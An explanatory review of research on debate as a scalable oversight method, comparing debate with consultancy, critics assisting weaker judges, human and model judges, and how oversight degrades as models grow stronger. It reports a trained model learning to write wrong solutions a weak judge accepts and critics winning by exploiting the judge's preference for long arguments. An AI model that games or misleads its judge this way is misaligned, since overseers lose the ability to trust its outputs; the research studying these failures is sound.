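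### Debate and hidden information

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model judges which is right. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the judge can recognise the better argument without being able to solve the problem.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question the model. In many experiments, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge would be right only 50% of the time by always believing the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate beat consultancy under these conditions, with both human and model judges.

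Part of debate's early success also came from debaters showing judges evidence the judges lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

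*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues avoided both complications by letting the judge see everything and by requiring no model to defend an answer it judged wrong. A strong model wrote a solution, argued for it, and then, as a critic, stated whether it agreed with it. In the comparison condition, the judge received the argument for the solution but not the critic's response.

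The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, measured by the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Strong model and judge | Change in F1 (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
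|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, so the results can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The gain for the large Qwen model fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

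Most of the improvement came from judges no longer approving wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In the three successful pairs, though, the judge's F1 score with the critic's help was within 3 points of the critic's own, so asking the critic directly would have given nearly the same result. The weaker judge would contribute more if the critic had a reason to mislead it, but these critics had none, since they were free to agree or disagree.

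### Training models to win debates

A model trained on a judge's verdicts has an incentive to mislead the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The training used only the judge's verdicts, and the researchers used the correct answers to measure the results.

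When the judge read only the solutions, the scores it gave rose while the model's true accuracy eventually fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected those solutions. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held near its peak.

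The model trained with debate peaked only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the model trained without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because without correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

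The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which stabilised the training but kept critics from explaining complicated errors fully. The researchers expect debate training to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. Debate can therefore protect a weak judge from being misled by one model, but the judge's biases still affect who wins.

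### Human judges and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models as judges of the same kind of debate. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

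| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |

People improved by 16 points, but they started below 50%, so they would have gained almost 9 points by flipping a coin the second time. The percentages imply about 92 people, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The evidence is somewhat better when the researchers add another group that read the same kind of debate, since 61.3% of the combined group chose correctly, compared with 48.8% of people after consultancy.

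Most of the models were already accurate before the debates, so they had much less room to improve than the people did. Even afterward, every model except Gemma was far more accurate than the people. The contrast in the title therefore refers to how much each group improved, rather than which judged better. Gemma's result is the most worrying, because its accuracy fell to near chance.

In other trials, Carro and colleagues told the judge models what to believe about the topic. Given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Given a true belief, it went from 91.4% to 93.4%, so the debate reinforced whichever belief it started with. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted a false belief somewhat better, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges were following instructions, though, and a belief learned in training might affect them differently.

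Discussion among judges helped only when the judges were different models. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models, with varied personas, improved in accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussing a debate. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of three copies, judges with a correct minority view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with an incorrect one switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels, judges gave up correct minority views 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time.

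### Letting the debaters change their minds

When debaters have fixed positions, the judge always has to settle the argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets debaters concede. Two models that have given different answers look for the exact point on which they disagree, and each can adopt the other's answer. On difficult expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The experiment was designed around disagreements where one of the two answers was right, so the judges of standard debates did no better than chance.

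The judge's skill has little effect on accuracy in the new method. Suppose the two models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 30%, and still disagree in 20%. A judge that accepts every agreement and flips a coin for the rest will be right 60% of the time. A judge that resolves 70% of the disagreements correctly will reach only 64%.

The method therefore depends on how honest and knowledgeable the stronger models are. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and say that both methods are vulnerable if the models aren't. A weak judge also has little protection when the models settle on the same wrong answer. None of these cases includes questions where both models began with the same mistake.

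### As the gap grows

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how oversight changes as the target gets stronger. The researchers rated overseers and targets on a scale like the one used for chess players, then compared the ratings in four games: the party game Mafia, debate, a search for hidden flaws in code, and wargames. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given difference in ratings, but it succeeded less often in every game as the target grew stronger.

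The study also covered nested oversight, where a weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Smaller steps make each stage easier but add more chances to fail. If three independent stages each work 90% of the time, all three will work only 73% of the time.

### Where checking is easier than solving

A weak judge has the best chance when checking a solution is easier than finding one. Elasky and colleagues' strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. A model that approved all its own solutions would be right only as often as it solved the problems, so the difference reflects some ability to check. But checking was also easier than solving in the two unsuccessful pairs, and their judges couldn't benefit from it.

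Confirming a fault is usually easier than confirming that there are none. If a critic gives an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program to confirm the failure. But if the critic finds nothing, the program may still contain a bug that neither model noticed.

This helps explain why CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic, was useful even though it sometimes invented faults. A human reviewer can test a reported bug, so a false alarm mostly just wastes the reviewer's time. False alarms about facts are harder to dismiss, because a reviewer who doesn't know the fact can't test them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so stronger critics won't necessarily make checking easier.

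Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics might help with open-ended work by dividing a difficult judgment into smaller ones, though they haven't tested this. A weak judge that can't evaluate a research proposal might still recognise an unjustified assumption once a critic points it out.
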